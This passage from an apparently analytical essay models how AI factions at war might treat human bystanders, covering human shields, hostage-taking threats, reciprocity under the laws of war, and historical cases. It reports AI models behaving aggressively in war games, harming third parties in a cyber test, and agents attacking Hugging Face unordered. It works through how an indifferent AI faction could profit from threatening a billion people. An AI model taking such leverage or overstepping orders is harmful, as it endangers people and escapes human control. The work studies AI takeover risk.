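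Jensen and colleagues did not measure civilian deaths, and neither they nor Drinkall had human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model in a simulated cyber test sometimes harmed third parties outside its assigned task.

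In all of these war games, the models played human governments with human populations. None of the games shows how a model would treat people who belonged to neither side and were in the way of its factories. The models also had nothing of their own to lose, and most came from companies that train them to be helpful and harmless to the public. A faction preparing for a real war might instead train its AI on games like these and reward it for winning.

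## Human shields and hostages against factions that value human life

If a faction values human life, its enemy can use people against it. The enemy can build weapons factories in the middle of cities, or threaten to kill people unless it gets what it wants. Neither tactic works against a faction that doesn't care whether people die. Caring about bystanders could therefore put a faction at a disadvantage even if protecting them took no resources.

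### The strategy-stealing argument

In 2019, Paul Christiano asked whether AI systems that serve people could compete with ones that do not. He started from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

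Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends this idea to AI. The assumption is that a group of people with AI systems of their own could copy any strategy an indifferent AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, and would do about as well with the same resources. If that is right, a human-aligned faction with half the world's industry should end up with about half the influence over the long-run future. It could build, spy and fight as its enemy did, and look after people once the war was over.

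He also described ways the assumption could fail. People are fragile, so an engineered disease could kill billions of them without damaging a machine. A human-aligned faction would gain nothing by releasing a disease in return. Christiano said that machines also depend on fragile infrastructure, which the human-aligned side could attack. This holds at least while its enemy relies on a few power grids and chip factories.

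Bargaining can also favour whichever side minds destruction less. Christiano imagined 1% of the agents in a world threatening to destroy everything unless the other 99% agreed to an even split. If the majority believed the threat, it would do better to give up half than to lose everything. The majority could make the same threat, but nobody would believe it unless the majority was just as willing to see everything destroyed.

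Valuing human life can also slow a faction down. The faction may stop to find out who is in a building, or refuse to test a weapon near a town, while its enemy does neither.

The copying argument is strongest when one side's loss is always the other's gain. A bystander's death is a loss to a human-aligned faction but usually no gain to an indifferent one, so the indifferent faction can use threats against people as leverage.

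### Factories in cities

Shielding means placing military assets among people so that the enemy will hold its fire, while hostage-taking means threatening people to extract a concession. The two can overlap, but shielding only requires the enemy not to attack, whereas hostage-taking requires it to give something up.

Suppose that an indifferent faction moves factories that supply 1% of its fighting strength into a city. The two sides are equally strong, and the exponent in Tullock's contest function is 2. The human-aligned faction would raise its chance of victory from 50% to 50.5% by destroying the factories. If it values the survival of all eight billion people exactly as much as victory, and every life equally, that half a percentage point is worth about 40 million lives, so it would bomb a city of ten million to destroy the factories.

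| Share of enemy strength behind the shield | Chance of victory lost by holding fire | People needed to deter an attack, if humanity is worth as much as victory | If humanity is worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 4 million | 400,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 40 million | 4 million |
| 10% | 5.2 points | 420 million | 42 million |

A faction that valued humanity at only 3% of the prize would have just enough reason to accept a month's delay at one doubling a year. It would still attack the factories in the middle row unless the strike would kill more than 1.3 billion people. A faction that weighs lives against victory in this way is hard to deter unless the target is minor or the crowd is enormous. *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) similarly concludes that guerrillas can use human shields to protect an arms depot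 or a mid-level command post, but not a missile launcher that is about to fire.

An absolute rule against killing bystanders would be much easier to exploit. The enemy could protect its whole war industry by keeping one bystander in every factory. The language models in Drinkall's simulated air wars had no such rule and often struck bridges and power stations, so shielding might not have worked well against them.

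An enemy also has to guess how much a faction cares. Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, models rebels who choose what share of their fighters to hide among civilians. Full-scale force in populated areas would kill a share *k* of the hidden fighters, and the government minds the resulting civilian deaths by an amount *θ*, on a scale where the rebels' entire force is worth 1. The government attacks only if the hidden share is greater than

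*θ* ÷ *k*

If *k* is 0.5 and *θ* is 0.2, the rebels can safely hide 40% of their fighters. If the government cares twice as much about civilian deaths, they can hide 80%. When both sides know *θ*, the rebels stop at the limit and no civilians die. Civilians die when the rebels are unsure of *θ*, because some governments turn out to be more ruthless than the rebels had hoped. These results assume that the government minds each additional death equally. If it minds later deaths more than earlier ones, it uses some force even when both sides know *θ*.

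AI factions that could judge each other's intentions accurately might kill fewer human shields than human armies do. But a human-aligned faction would want its enemy to underestimate how much it cared about human life, and the most convincing way to give that impression would be to bomb a target despite the human shields around it.

### A threat against a billion people

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob thinks she is more than 10% likely to go through with it, he loses less on average by paying. If he refuses, pressing the button makes sense for Alice only if it earns her more than the $500 later, for example by making somebody else over 50 percentage points more likely to pay her $1,000.

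Suppose a faction indifferent to human life could kill a billion people, about an eighth of humanity, using 0.5% of its strength. It threatens to do so unless an equally strong, human-aligned enemy scraps some of its weapons. If the enemy values humanity as highly as victory, it would give up as much as 12.5 percentage points of its chance of winning to save those people. If it were certain that refusing would lead to the killings, it would scrap up to 22.5% of its strength, which would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 37.5%. If it put the risk of the killings at 40%, it would scrap up to 9.5%.

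These figures assume that the people would otherwise survive no matter who won. If the hostage-taker would let everyone die after its victory, disarming puts all eight billion at greater risk to save one billion. In that case, the human-aligned faction should scrap no more than about 6%, even if it were certain the hostages would be killed.

The threat is easier to believe than Alice's. Carrying it out would lower the hostage-taker's own chance of victory by only a quarter of a percentage point, while a concession of 9.5% would raise it by five points. Killing the billion people would be worthwhile if it made one later concession of that size just five percentage points more likely. The hostage-taker could also kill a million first to show that it was serious, and it would still have almost all its hostages.

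### The law and its gaps

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also contains the rule of proportionality, prohibits human shields. A party to a war may not use the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack, or direct their movements for that purpose. Under Article 51(8), a violation by one party does not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The prohibition on human shields is also part of customary law, as *Rule 97. Human Shields* sets out.

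An attacker must therefore still weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage. *A Chink in the Armor* covers lawyers' disagreement about how much the shields should count in that comparison. Giving them less than full weight makes shielding less effective against an army that respects the law, and so less attractive, but it also reduces protection for people who mostly had no choice about being there. The article mentions Syrian soldiers who forced children to stand at the windows of a military bus so that the children's families would not fire on it.

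Ethics & International Affairs points out that civilians who volunteer to shield a target are taking an active part in the war, which makes them legitimate legal targets and therefore useless as shields.

### How often shields have worked

No systematic count of how often shields deter attacks seems to exist, and Humphreys's slides leave testing against data for later. Individual cases go back a long way. *Human Shields, Sovereign Power, and the Evisceration of the Civilian* (Gordon and Perugini, 2017) traces the modern legal debate to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. French irregulars kept wrecking trains that carried German troops, so the Germans made prominent local citizens ride on the engines. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim wrote that this "always proved effective", but he was not a neutral judge, since he defended using the practice against irregular fighters.

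In videos that Israel released from the 2008–09 war in Gaza, Hamas put civilians on the roofs of buildings suspected of storing weapons, and Israeli forces held back each time. An article in Ethics & International Affairs cites the videos as evidence that shields are remarkably effective. But the Israeli army chose the videos to show its restraint, so they are weak evidence of how often it fired anyway.

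Shields seem to delay large operations more often than they stop them. In August 2016, American forces held their fire while Islamic State fighters fled the Syrian town of Manbij in convoys with civilians. In June of that year, Iraqi forces had paused outside Fallujah because of fears for 50,000 people inside, but they took the city by the end of the month. In the autumn, the United Nations warned that Islamic State was using tens of thousands of people in Mosul as shields, but the attack went ahead and thousands of civilians died.

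Iraq tried holding foreigners before the 1991 Gulf War. Schmitt's *Human Shields* notes that Saddam Hussein called them his "special guests". Iraq released them in December 1990, a month before the bombing started, so nobody found out whether holding them would have prevented it.

A more recent case is just as hard to interpret. In April 2026, as an American deadline approached, Iranian officials urged civilians, including children, to gather around power plants, as Vilches Arguello (2026) describes in *Iran Calls on Children, Civilians to Form Human Shields Around Power Plants*. Officials claimed that more than 14 million people had joined, though early pictures showed dozens at each site, according to The News. A ceasefire followed, but after it collapsed, American strikes hit Iranian bridges and energy sites, according to Formosa Deportiva's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful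 Target*. The human chains may not have affected the ceasefire or the later strikes.

Opinion experiments are some indirect evidence that an attacker weighs lives against military gain. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* summarises one in which Americans preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. OpenGlobalRights describes another, in which respondents considered an artillery strike that would kill 200 Afghan civilians but spare American soldiers a dangerous assault. Support for the strike fell as the number of soldiers it would save dropped from 50 to five. Neither experiment involved human shields, and members of the public do not choose targets.

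### How attackers came to discount shields

Calling people human shields can make it easier to justify killing them. Gordon and Perugini added up the people described as shields in major English-language publications over the year to October 2016. They found seven volunteers, 9,456 people whom fighters had forced into the role, and about 3.35 million who simply lived near the fighting.

Whether the press called civilians human shields also depended on who was defending the city. When Islamic State attacked Mosul in June 2014, thousands of Iraqi soldiers were stationed among its residents, but Gordon and Perugini found no article calling the residents shields. Two years later, when Islamic State was defending Mosul, the press used the term widely. They argue that it excused civilian deaths before the assault began. However, press articles cannot show how commanders made their decisions, and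 Islamic State did force people into Mosul.

Official guidance gives attackers some latitude to discount shields. The US Defense Department's 2015 law of war manual tells commanders to keep taking feasible precautions when an enemy uses shields, but adds that they will probably be less able to reduce the risk to civilians. The legal scholar Adil Haque called the department's position indefensible. Gordon and Perugini say they wrote their later history of human shields partly because they kept encountering Israel's argument that it was not responsible for civilian casualties if Palestinian armed groups had put civilians in front of military targets.

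Israel's rules in Gaza show how quickly an attacker can change the number of deaths it will accept. Hours after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's military authorised mid-ranking officers to order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported in The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. Country News reports that the military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces had kept to the law. After a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp, *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) judged Israel's tolerance for civilian deaths to be several times that of the United States in its war against Islamic State. The Hamas attack had just killed about 1,200 people, so shock and anger may explain the change better than any calculation about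 shields.

An AI faction could make the same change even more easily by lowering the weight its targeting software gives to people near enemy factories. The enemy might then move fewer factories into cities, but people already living near factories would be in much greater danger.

### Refusing to concede

A faction could also make it known that it never gives in to threats. An enemy that believed this would gain nothing by making a threat and would waste weapons by carrying it out. The faction would not have to refuse every time, as long as threats left the enemy worse off on average. Alice gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he refuses and she presses the button, so she loses money on average if he pays less than one time in three. The faction threatening a billion people gains five percentage points from a concession and loses a quarter of a point from a refusal, so its enemy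 would have to give in less than one time in 21 to make the threats unprofitable. A defender has to refuse more consistently when the faction making the threats loses less by killing people.

This works only if the hostage-taker adjusts to the policy. It might instead commit to carrying out every threat, whatever response it expects, and leave the other side to adjust. There is no obvious reason for one commitment to prevail over the other, and if both sides keep theirs, the hostages die.

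Refusing to make concessions can also hurt bystanders, because an enemy that gets nothing for sparing people has no reason to leave their farmland alone. A human-aligned faction would therefore want to refuse extortion but still reward restraint, for example by promising a share of the prize to an enemy that slowed its industry to keep people alive. A threat is extortion if the enemy would carry out the harm only to win concessions. An extortionist would claim that it had always intended to cover the land with solar panels, and its opponent might have no way to check.

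### Hiding people and threatening machines

A faction could scatter people among small, well-hidden shelters so that its enemy could reach fewer of them. Large shelters might make matters worse, since a million people who share one supply of air and power are easy to threaten together. If the faction counts every life equally, hiding 10,000 people would do almost nothing to reduce its enemy's leverage, because the enemy could still threaten the other eight billion. Hiding that many could remove most of the leverage if the faction cares mainly about preventing human extinction.

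A human-aligned faction could also make threats in kind, because an indifferent faction still wants something, even if only factories and territory. However, the human-aligned faction is already attacking those in the war, so to add pressure it would have to threaten something it had been holding back. It might promise to spend its last weapons wrecking whatever its enemy wanted if that enemy massacred bystanders and went on to win.

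Suppose it could destroy 5% of the prize in this way. The hostage-taker has about an even chance of winning, so carrying out its threat would now lose it another 2.5% of the prize on average. The killings would then benefit the hostage-taker only if they made a later concession about 55 percentage points more likely, which puts it in roughly Alice's position. But the promise of revenge has the same weakness as any other threat, because a defeated faction would gain nothing by keeping it and might kill the surviving bystanders by doing so.

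### Whether it helps bystanders to be worth threatening

Bystanders are most useful as shields and hostages when an indifferent faction fights a human-aligned one, which gives the indifferent faction a reason to keep some of them alive. If the human-aligned faction valued humanity as highly as victory, 420 million people could protect factories that supplied a tenth of the indifferent faction's strength. Sheltering that many at 10 kilowatts each would take 4.2 terawatts, or 0.35% of the power of an industry at Earth's heat limit. This would lower the indifferent faction's chance of victory by less than 0.2 percentage points, while losing the factories would lower it by about five. The faction could therefore keep hundreds of millions of people alive as shields, compared with the 10,000 it might keep out of curiosity.

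Hostages would live beside some of the most important targets of the war, and the faction holding them would have no further use for them once it had won or its enemy had stopped caring about them. Whether they were better off than if nobody had valued them would depend on what the faction's industry would otherwise have done. If it would have starved nearly everyone, even a few years as a hostage is an improvement. If the factions would have fought mostly in space and left people alone, the enemy's concern endangers people who would otherwise have been safe.

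When both factions are human-aligned, a threat to kill bystanders is mostly a bluff. If a faction valued humanity as highly as victory, killing a billion people would be as bad to it as losing 12.5% of the value of victory, 50 times what an indifferent faction would lose by using the same weapons. Human shields would still work, and might be very tempting, because each side could count on the other's reluctance to fire.

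This changes if each faction cares only about its own population, as the AI systems of rival states might. Each could then threaten the other's cities, much as nuclear-armed states do now. An article in Ethics & International Affairs argues that shielding is morally preferable to such deterrence if the shields consent or their community has fairly conscripted them, because deterrence threatens enemy civilians who never agreed to the risk.

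If two warring factions are both indifferent to human life, people are useless to either as shields or hostages against the other. Neither side would bother to move a factory into a city to protect it from attack, or to keep the city's people fed so that they could serve as shields. A strong third power that cared about these people could protect them by threatening to join the war, but both sides could also take hostages and demand that it stay out.

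## Whether reciprocity under the laws of war would bind AI combatants

Armies at war sometimes keep to a limit for years with no court or police force above them. One reason is reciprocity, in which each side keeps the limit because it expects the other to abandon it after any violation. Reciprocity does not depend on kindness, so even two AI factions indifferent to people could use it to hold each other to a rule. If both gave up an equal share of their strength, neither would lower its chance of winning.

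Reciprocity works only if each side would lose something if the limit collapsed, can see when the other side breaks it, and can retaliate in kind. The war must also last long enough for retaliation to do harm. Reciprocity is poorly suited to protecting bystanders, because they belong to neither of the sides that would retaliate.

### When keeping a limit pays

Suppose that a war goes on in rounds, and that each round is worth *R* to each side if both keep a limit and *P* if both break it. A side that breaks the limit while the other keeps it gets *T*, which is more than *R*. Each side keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and never keeps it again after that. If *δ* is the chance that the war continues for another round, a violator gets *T* once and *P* from then on, while a side that complies keeps getting *R*. Complying pays when

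*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

If mutual restraint is worth 4 a round, mutual violation 1 and cheating 5, restraint is at least as good as cheating when the war has at least a 25% chance of continuing after each round. If cheating is worth 13, that chance must be at least 75%.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the victim takes *n* rounds to respond, *δ* in the formula becomes *δⁿ*. If a war has a 90% chance each month of lasting another month, the limit worth 5 to a cheat would survive even if a response took 13 months. The limit worth 13 would survive only if the response came within two months. If a faction can win the war outright by breaking a limit once, there is no later round in which to punish it.

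### Compliance in twentieth-century wars

James Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, tested how far real enemies behaved like this in wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he rated how each side treated the other on nine matters, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. The ratings combine how serious the violations were with how often they occurred.

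Of the 947 ratings for which he had evidence, 41% were for full compliance, 32% for high compliance, 21% for low compliance and 6% for noncompliance. Enemies tended to behave alike. Of 1,066 comparisons between one side's rating and the other's, 580 (54%) matched and only 76 (7%) were more than one level apart. If the two sides' conduct had been unrelated, only about a third would have matched, and more than a fifth would have been more than one level apart.

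The timing of violations suggests that armies reacted to each other, rather than behaving alike only because they were in the same brutal war. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had roughly a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. Morrow warns that these figures do not prove that the later violations were retaliation, or show how large they were. He also found that reciprocity was looser than tit for tat, in which each side copies the other's last move.

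Treaties seem to have strengthened these responses. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct depended on the other's 28% to 162% more strongly than in other cases. Commanders, rather than ordinary soldiers, control most violations involving chemical weapons, ceasefires, aerial bombing and conduct at sea. On these issues, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified, and in 37% when neither had. This comparison probably overstates the effect of treaties, because the cases without ratification include all the aerial bombing, for which no treaty has ever come into force.

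*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) also found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply, while ratification did not change how other states behaved, possibly because voters can punish a leader who breaks a public promise. An AI faction that answered to nobody would not have that reason to keep its word, so ratifying a treaty might not change its behavior either.

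Compliance was best on chemical weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes much of this difference to how easily individuals can break a rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless a commander supplies it, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian, and the enemy may not be able to tell whether anyone ordered the killing. Civilians also often cannot hit back.

Warring sides rarely showed restraint when their enemies did not. When one side complied while the other committed frequent, major violations, the complying side usually lacked the means to retaliate. North Korea, for example, could not retaliate when United Nations forces bombed its cities. Morrow found only seven cases in which a side seemed to have chosen restraint despite such violations, all involving wounded enemies.

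In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a comment on Morrow's later book, the law professor Eric Posner explains why some rules fail. A state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, even if its enemy then breaks the rule too. In the formula, *P* is greater than *R* for that state, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it. A rule against covering farmland with solar panels might fail in this way if one faction depended on land and the other already had its power stations in space.

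### Treaties and the killing of civilians

Another large study, Valentino, Huth and Croco's *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than states that had not. This held even when the signatory was a democracy, when both sides had signed, and when the world wars were left out.

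Like Downes, Valentino and colleagues found that states killed more civilians in long wars of attrition and when they had expansive war aims. They also found more killing of civilians in wars against guerrillas. They conclude that states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or reduce the enemy's war production.

The two studies conflict less than they seem, partly because they measured different things. Morrow rated compliance on nine issues, of which the treatment of civilians had the worst record, whereas Valentino and colleagues counted only civilian deaths. For example, a treaty could make armies less likely to use gas without saving any civilians from starving in a siege.

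The two studies also tested different claims. Morrow's main finding is that joint ratification makes each side respond more strongly to the other, which can save lives while both comply but lead to more deaths once one side stops. In his data, ratification makes hardly any difference to compliance until he accounts for other influences, such as the enemy's conduct and the matter at issue. The study of civilian deaths is more relevant to bystanders, and it gives little reason to expect a signed treaty to protect them.

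### Poison gas and city bombing

In the Second World War, the same enemies kept one limit and broke another. In the First World War, Germany had released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, claiming that the treaty banned only gas in projectiles. Britain and France retaliated with gas as soon as they could produce it, and before long all three were using it routinely.

After 1939, Germany and the Western Allies had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against each other's armies or cities. Each expected the other to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. In December 1943, German bombers at Bari, Italy, hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The accidental release killed dozens of people, but neither side began a gas war.

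The fear of retaliation that protected London from gas did not protect people who could not retaliate and had no one to do it for them. Japan used gas in China, whose army could not retaliate with gas, and Nazi Germany murdered millions of Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers.

The limit on bombing cities collapsed within about a year. In September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all said they would spare civilians if their enemies did. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month and the centre of Rotterdam the following May. Britain then began attacking industrial targets in German towns. In August 1940, German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began bombing London night after night. By 1945, Allied bombing had killed several hundred thousand German civilians.

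Reciprocity sped up this collapse, because each raid gave the other side a reason for its next one. Any use of gas was a clear violation, but violations were much harder to identify in bombing, because a bomb that hit a house might have been aimed at a nearby railway yard. Both sides also expected bombing to achieve more than gas, which depended on the wind and did less harm to soldiers with masks.

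Most of the danger to people living among machine factories would resemble bombing, because a faction could build one more power station or clear one more valley without any single step looking like a violation. A limit as clear as the ban on poison gas would have to prohibit something completely, such as any use of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere or any factory on a particular continent.

### Goldstein's limited-war game

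The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers whether humans and AIs of roughly equal power could limit a war between them. He gives each side a choice between limited and total war, with these values:

| | Enemy fights a limited war | Enemy fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Faction fights a limited war** | 0.4 for each | 0 for the faction, 0.3 for the enemy |
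| **Faction fights a total war** | 0.3 for the faction, 0 for the enemy | 0.1 for each |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If a faction thinks its enemy will show restraint with probability *q*, limited war is worth 0.4*q* to it. Total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Limited war is therefore the better choice when

0.4*q* > 0.1 + 0.2*q*

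which means that *q* must be greater than 0.5. The faction should hold back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

A little concern for people would make the faction more willing to take the risk. If its restraint saved lives that it valued at 0.05, whatever the enemy did, limited war would be worth 0.05 + 0.4*q*. The faction would then need only a 25% chance that the enemy would hold back to justify limiting its own attacks, while an indifferent enemy would still need a 50% chance that the faction would do the same.

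These values are illustrative, and they leave out a temptation to cheat that could be decisive in an industrial race. In Goldstein's game, a faction that is sure its enemy will hold back does best to hold back too. But in an even race, a faction raises its chance of winning by speeding ahead while its rival pauses. Even if it trusted its rival completely, it would hold back only if it also feared what its rival would do later.

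To address the problem of trust, Goldstein turns to focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two armies can often settle on a limit such as a shoreline or a ban on nuclear weapons without discussing it, because each can see that it will stand out to the other. An army that stopped at some arbitrary place inland would find it harder to convince anyone that it meant to stay there.

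Many such limits depend on symmetry. A government that spares its enemy's cities gives the enemy a reason to do the same, as Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued about nuclear war in 1962. Goldstein thinks AIs may have nothing comparable to protect. They may have no civilians, since any AI system might be able to fight. They may also have no cities or territory, and a biological weapon that killed millions of people might not harm them. He argues that tit for tat cannot work if humans have no way to answer an attack on a city in kind.

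He also points out that the computers running the AIs may be inside human cities, so humans could not attack them without killing their own people. The two sides would lack the distance that helps keep peace between states on different continents.

### When AIs fight each other

A reader commenting on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that it treats humans as one party and AIs as another, a division the reader thought unlikely. Goldstein replied that AIs might find ways to make decisions together, and that his argument needs only one AI, or one group acting together, powerful enough to compete with states.

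If the AIs instead split into rival factions, those factions would have much of the symmetry that AIs and humans lack. Both would have data centres, chip factories and power supplies, so each could answer an attack on its own facilities by attacking the other's. If they held different planets or groups of asteroids, they would also have borders and distance between them. Two AI factions might therefore find it easier to limit a war than AIs and humans would.

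But the limits would protect what the factions value. They might agree not to fill useful orbits with debris, or not to attack the power supplies that keep stored data intact. Neither faction would lose anything if the other killed bystanders, so neither would have a reason to ask for a rule against it or punish violations. Bystanders would be worse off than the humans in Goldstein's war, who can at least threaten the AIs they are fighting.

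Some limits on fighting might help people by accident. Two AI factions indifferent to humans could agree to fight only in space because each wanted to keep its factories on Earth, and the atmosphere would be an obvious boundary. The agreement would spare people from bombardment as long as the factories mattered, but it would not stop either faction from taking farmland or overheating the planet.

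If both factions cared about everyone, each would have something to lose, but neither could sensibly retaliate in kind. A faction that responded to the deaths of a million people by killing another million would be killing people it wanted to protect, so it would have to retaliate against machines instead. If only one faction cared, it would face the same problem, and its enemy would have no people of its own to worry about.

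Reciprocity would work best between the AI systems of two rival states if each system cared only about its own state's population and could threaten the other's. Even then, nobody would retaliate for people living outside both states.

### Cities for data centres

Goldstein's suggestions for restoring symmetry include separating civilian AIs from military ones, giving AIs physical bodies and setting aside a territory for them, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that enemies could publish "price lists" stating what they would destroy in return for each loss. A list for a war with AIs might match each human city with a cluster of computers.

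A human-aligned faction could use such a list to bargain with an indifferent one. Suppose it offers to spare data centres that provide 1% of its enemy's strength if the enemy spares certain cities. As with factories of the same value hidden in a city, sparing the data centres would lower its chance of victory by half a percentage point. A faction that valued humanity as highly as victory would accept that if doing so saved more than 40 million people. The indifferent faction should accept if destroying or clearing the cities would raise its own chance of victory by less than half a point. Both conditions could easily be met, since most cities would contain little of such value to a machine army.

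The bargain would last only while the indifferent faction valued the data centres and the human-aligned faction could still destroy them. If the indifferent faction moved its computing elsewhere, it could attack the cities without losing anything.

Human armies have seldom enforced limits in this way. Morrow looked for signs that states answered violations on one matter with violations on another, such as killing prisoners because the enemy had bombed a city. He tested 28 possible links between enemies' conduct on different matters. Only five passed a lenient statistical test that about three would pass by chance, and two of those five ran in the opposite direction. He found no sign of a regular practice, though his test could not rule out individual cases.

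One case he describes suggests why such exchanges are hard to manage. In 1942, Japan passed a law that made air raids on its territory a crime punishable by death or a long prison sentence. A Japanese colonel later testified that the law was meant to frighten American mothers into opposing the war. The raids grew much heavier anyway. In August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, the colonel and other officers took 17 captured American airmen outside Fukuoka and beheaded them. They did it for revenge, since there were no more raids to deter.

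AI factions might do better if they could agree on an exact penalty for each violation and retaliate only as they had announced. But both sides would have to accept the same penalties, and a faction that undervalued cities would keep finding violations worth the penalty.

### Outside enforcement

Courts are the most familiar outside enforcers apart from a third power willing to fight for bystanders, but they can usually try only the losers. An American military commission sentenced the colonel from Fukuoka to death in 1948, and General Douglas MacArthur reduced the sentence to life with hard labour. If Japan had won, nobody would have tried him. An AI faction that expected to win would have little to fear from a trial, and one that expected to lose might assume that its enemy would destroy it anyway.

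Weak enforcement can also weaken restraint among those who still comply. PRIO's *Protection of Civilians in Crisis* argues that repeated, unpunished war crimes erode states' trust that others will obey the law. It recommends both condemning violations and keeping the law in line with states' interests. If bystanders were no use to either combatant, the combatants would need some other interest in sparing them, such as trade with a third power that wanted people alive.

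### Law among AIs

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that AIs might leave people alone for a different reason, their need for law among themselves. They would own things, make contracts and disagree, and settling disputes by known rules would often take fewer resources than using force. If AIs grew up within human legal systems, humans would already have property and rights under those rules. Robbing or killing humans might make every other AI wonder whether its own rights were safe, particularly if it expected newer and stronger AIs to overtake it. People today leave retirees' savings alone for partly similar reasons.

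In peacetime, this argument holds under very weak assumptions. By killing everyone, an AI power would add perhaps a billionth to what it could otherwise expect to have. If doing so raised the chance that other AIs would seize its property by even two in a billion, it would lose more than it gained. The argument is much weaker in war. If sparing people would lower a faction's chance of victory by three percentage points, the argument would favor sparing them only if killing them would damage the law enough to lower the faction's prospects by more than that.

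Two factions at war have also stopped settling their main dispute by law, but each might still keep law within its own ranks, and people living under its rule might benefit. How much they benefited would depend on who enforced the law. Morrow notes that US President Richard Nixon could have ordered paratroopers to arrest Congress in 1974, but that their commander would almost certainly have refused. Law can restrain a powerful leader when enough other people expect one another to uphold it. It might restrain the leader of a faction of many independent AIs in the same way, but a faction made up of copies that all wanted the same thing might have no member who would refuse such an order.

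AIs could also accept the laws of war but exclude humans from protection under them. In 1602, soldiers of the Duke of Savoy tried to climb the walls of Geneva, and the city hanged 13 prisoners the next day. The Genevans argued that the duke had not declared war, so the men were criminals with no right to be treated as prisoners of war. They could therefore kill these captives without giving up the rule that protected others.

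AIs might similarly say that rights belong only to those who can sign contracts or defend themselves. The difference between humans and machines would be an obvious place to draw the line, and strong AIs would have little reason to think they would lose their rights next, though weaker ones might be less sure. Hanson's argument is therefore most convincing for a large society of AIs with unequal power, and least convincing for two giant factions that have little to fear from anyone except each other.

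### Verification and machine speed

A faction could punish only the violations it detected. In 1942, Japan promised to follow the rules of a prisoner-of-war treaty it had not ratified, then treated prisoners appallingly. Its enemies could not see inside the camps. An AI faction could probably observe much more, especially from space. Satellites could detect the heat from factories large enough to threaten Earth's climate, as well as new solar farms covering whole provinces. A limit on industry on Earth might therefore be easier to check than most human arms agreements.

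It could be much harder to tell who was responsible for a disaster. If millions of people died in an epidemic, each faction might blame the other, or a laboratory accident. Crops could fail because of one side's smoke, the other side's heat or an ordinary drought. A faction might secretly kill people to make its enemy look guilty.

AI armies might remove one source of confusion, because machines that reliably followed orders would not loot a village on their own initiative. Killing civilians might then become more like using gas, which requires a decision from above. But better discipline would not stop violations that governments choose as policy, which in Morrow's data were more serious on average than those committed by individuals. Perfect discipline is not certain either, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no orders to do so.

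False alarms become more dangerous when machines respond quickly. Suppose a system checks for violations once a second and wrongly reports one in every million checks. It makes 86,400 checks a day, so if the errors are independent, it has an 8% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day and a 93% chance over a month. If both sides retaliate automatically and never return to observing a limit, the limit is unlikely to last a month.

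A quick response does leave a cheat less time to benefit, but Goldstein cites Schelling's warning that hurried decisions produce more errors. A faction could wait a day before responding to check the evidence and ask its enemy for an explanation. If the enemy really had begun racing ahead, the wait would lower the faction's chance of victory by about 0.1 percentage points at one doubling a year. The faction might well accept that to avoid ending a useful limit by mistake. At one doubling a month, each day of waiting would lower its chance by 1.1 points, and it would be under much more pressure to retaliate before investigating.

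## What happened to neutral states in the two world wars

A neutral state is much like a bystander. It takes no part in the war, but it may have a road, harbour or mine that one side wants, and that side gives something up by leaving it alone. The two world wars provide 36 European cases, counting a country twice if it was neutral at the start of both.

*The Economics of Neutrality* (Golson, 2011) lists 16 European neutrals in September 1939. Adding Luxembourg, Iceland and the three Baltic states brings the total to 21. The table leaves out very small states such as Monaco. For 1939 it also leaves out Italy, which was already Germany's ally, and the Soviet Union, which soon joined in the attack on Poland.

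| Outcome | Neutral at the start of August 1914 | Neutral at the start of September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out of the fighting | **6:** Denmark, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | **6:** Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Fought on one side | **6:** Ottoman Empire (1914), Italy and Bulgaria (1915), Portugal and Romania (1916), Greece (1917) | **4:** Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary and Romania, all with Germany by 1941 |
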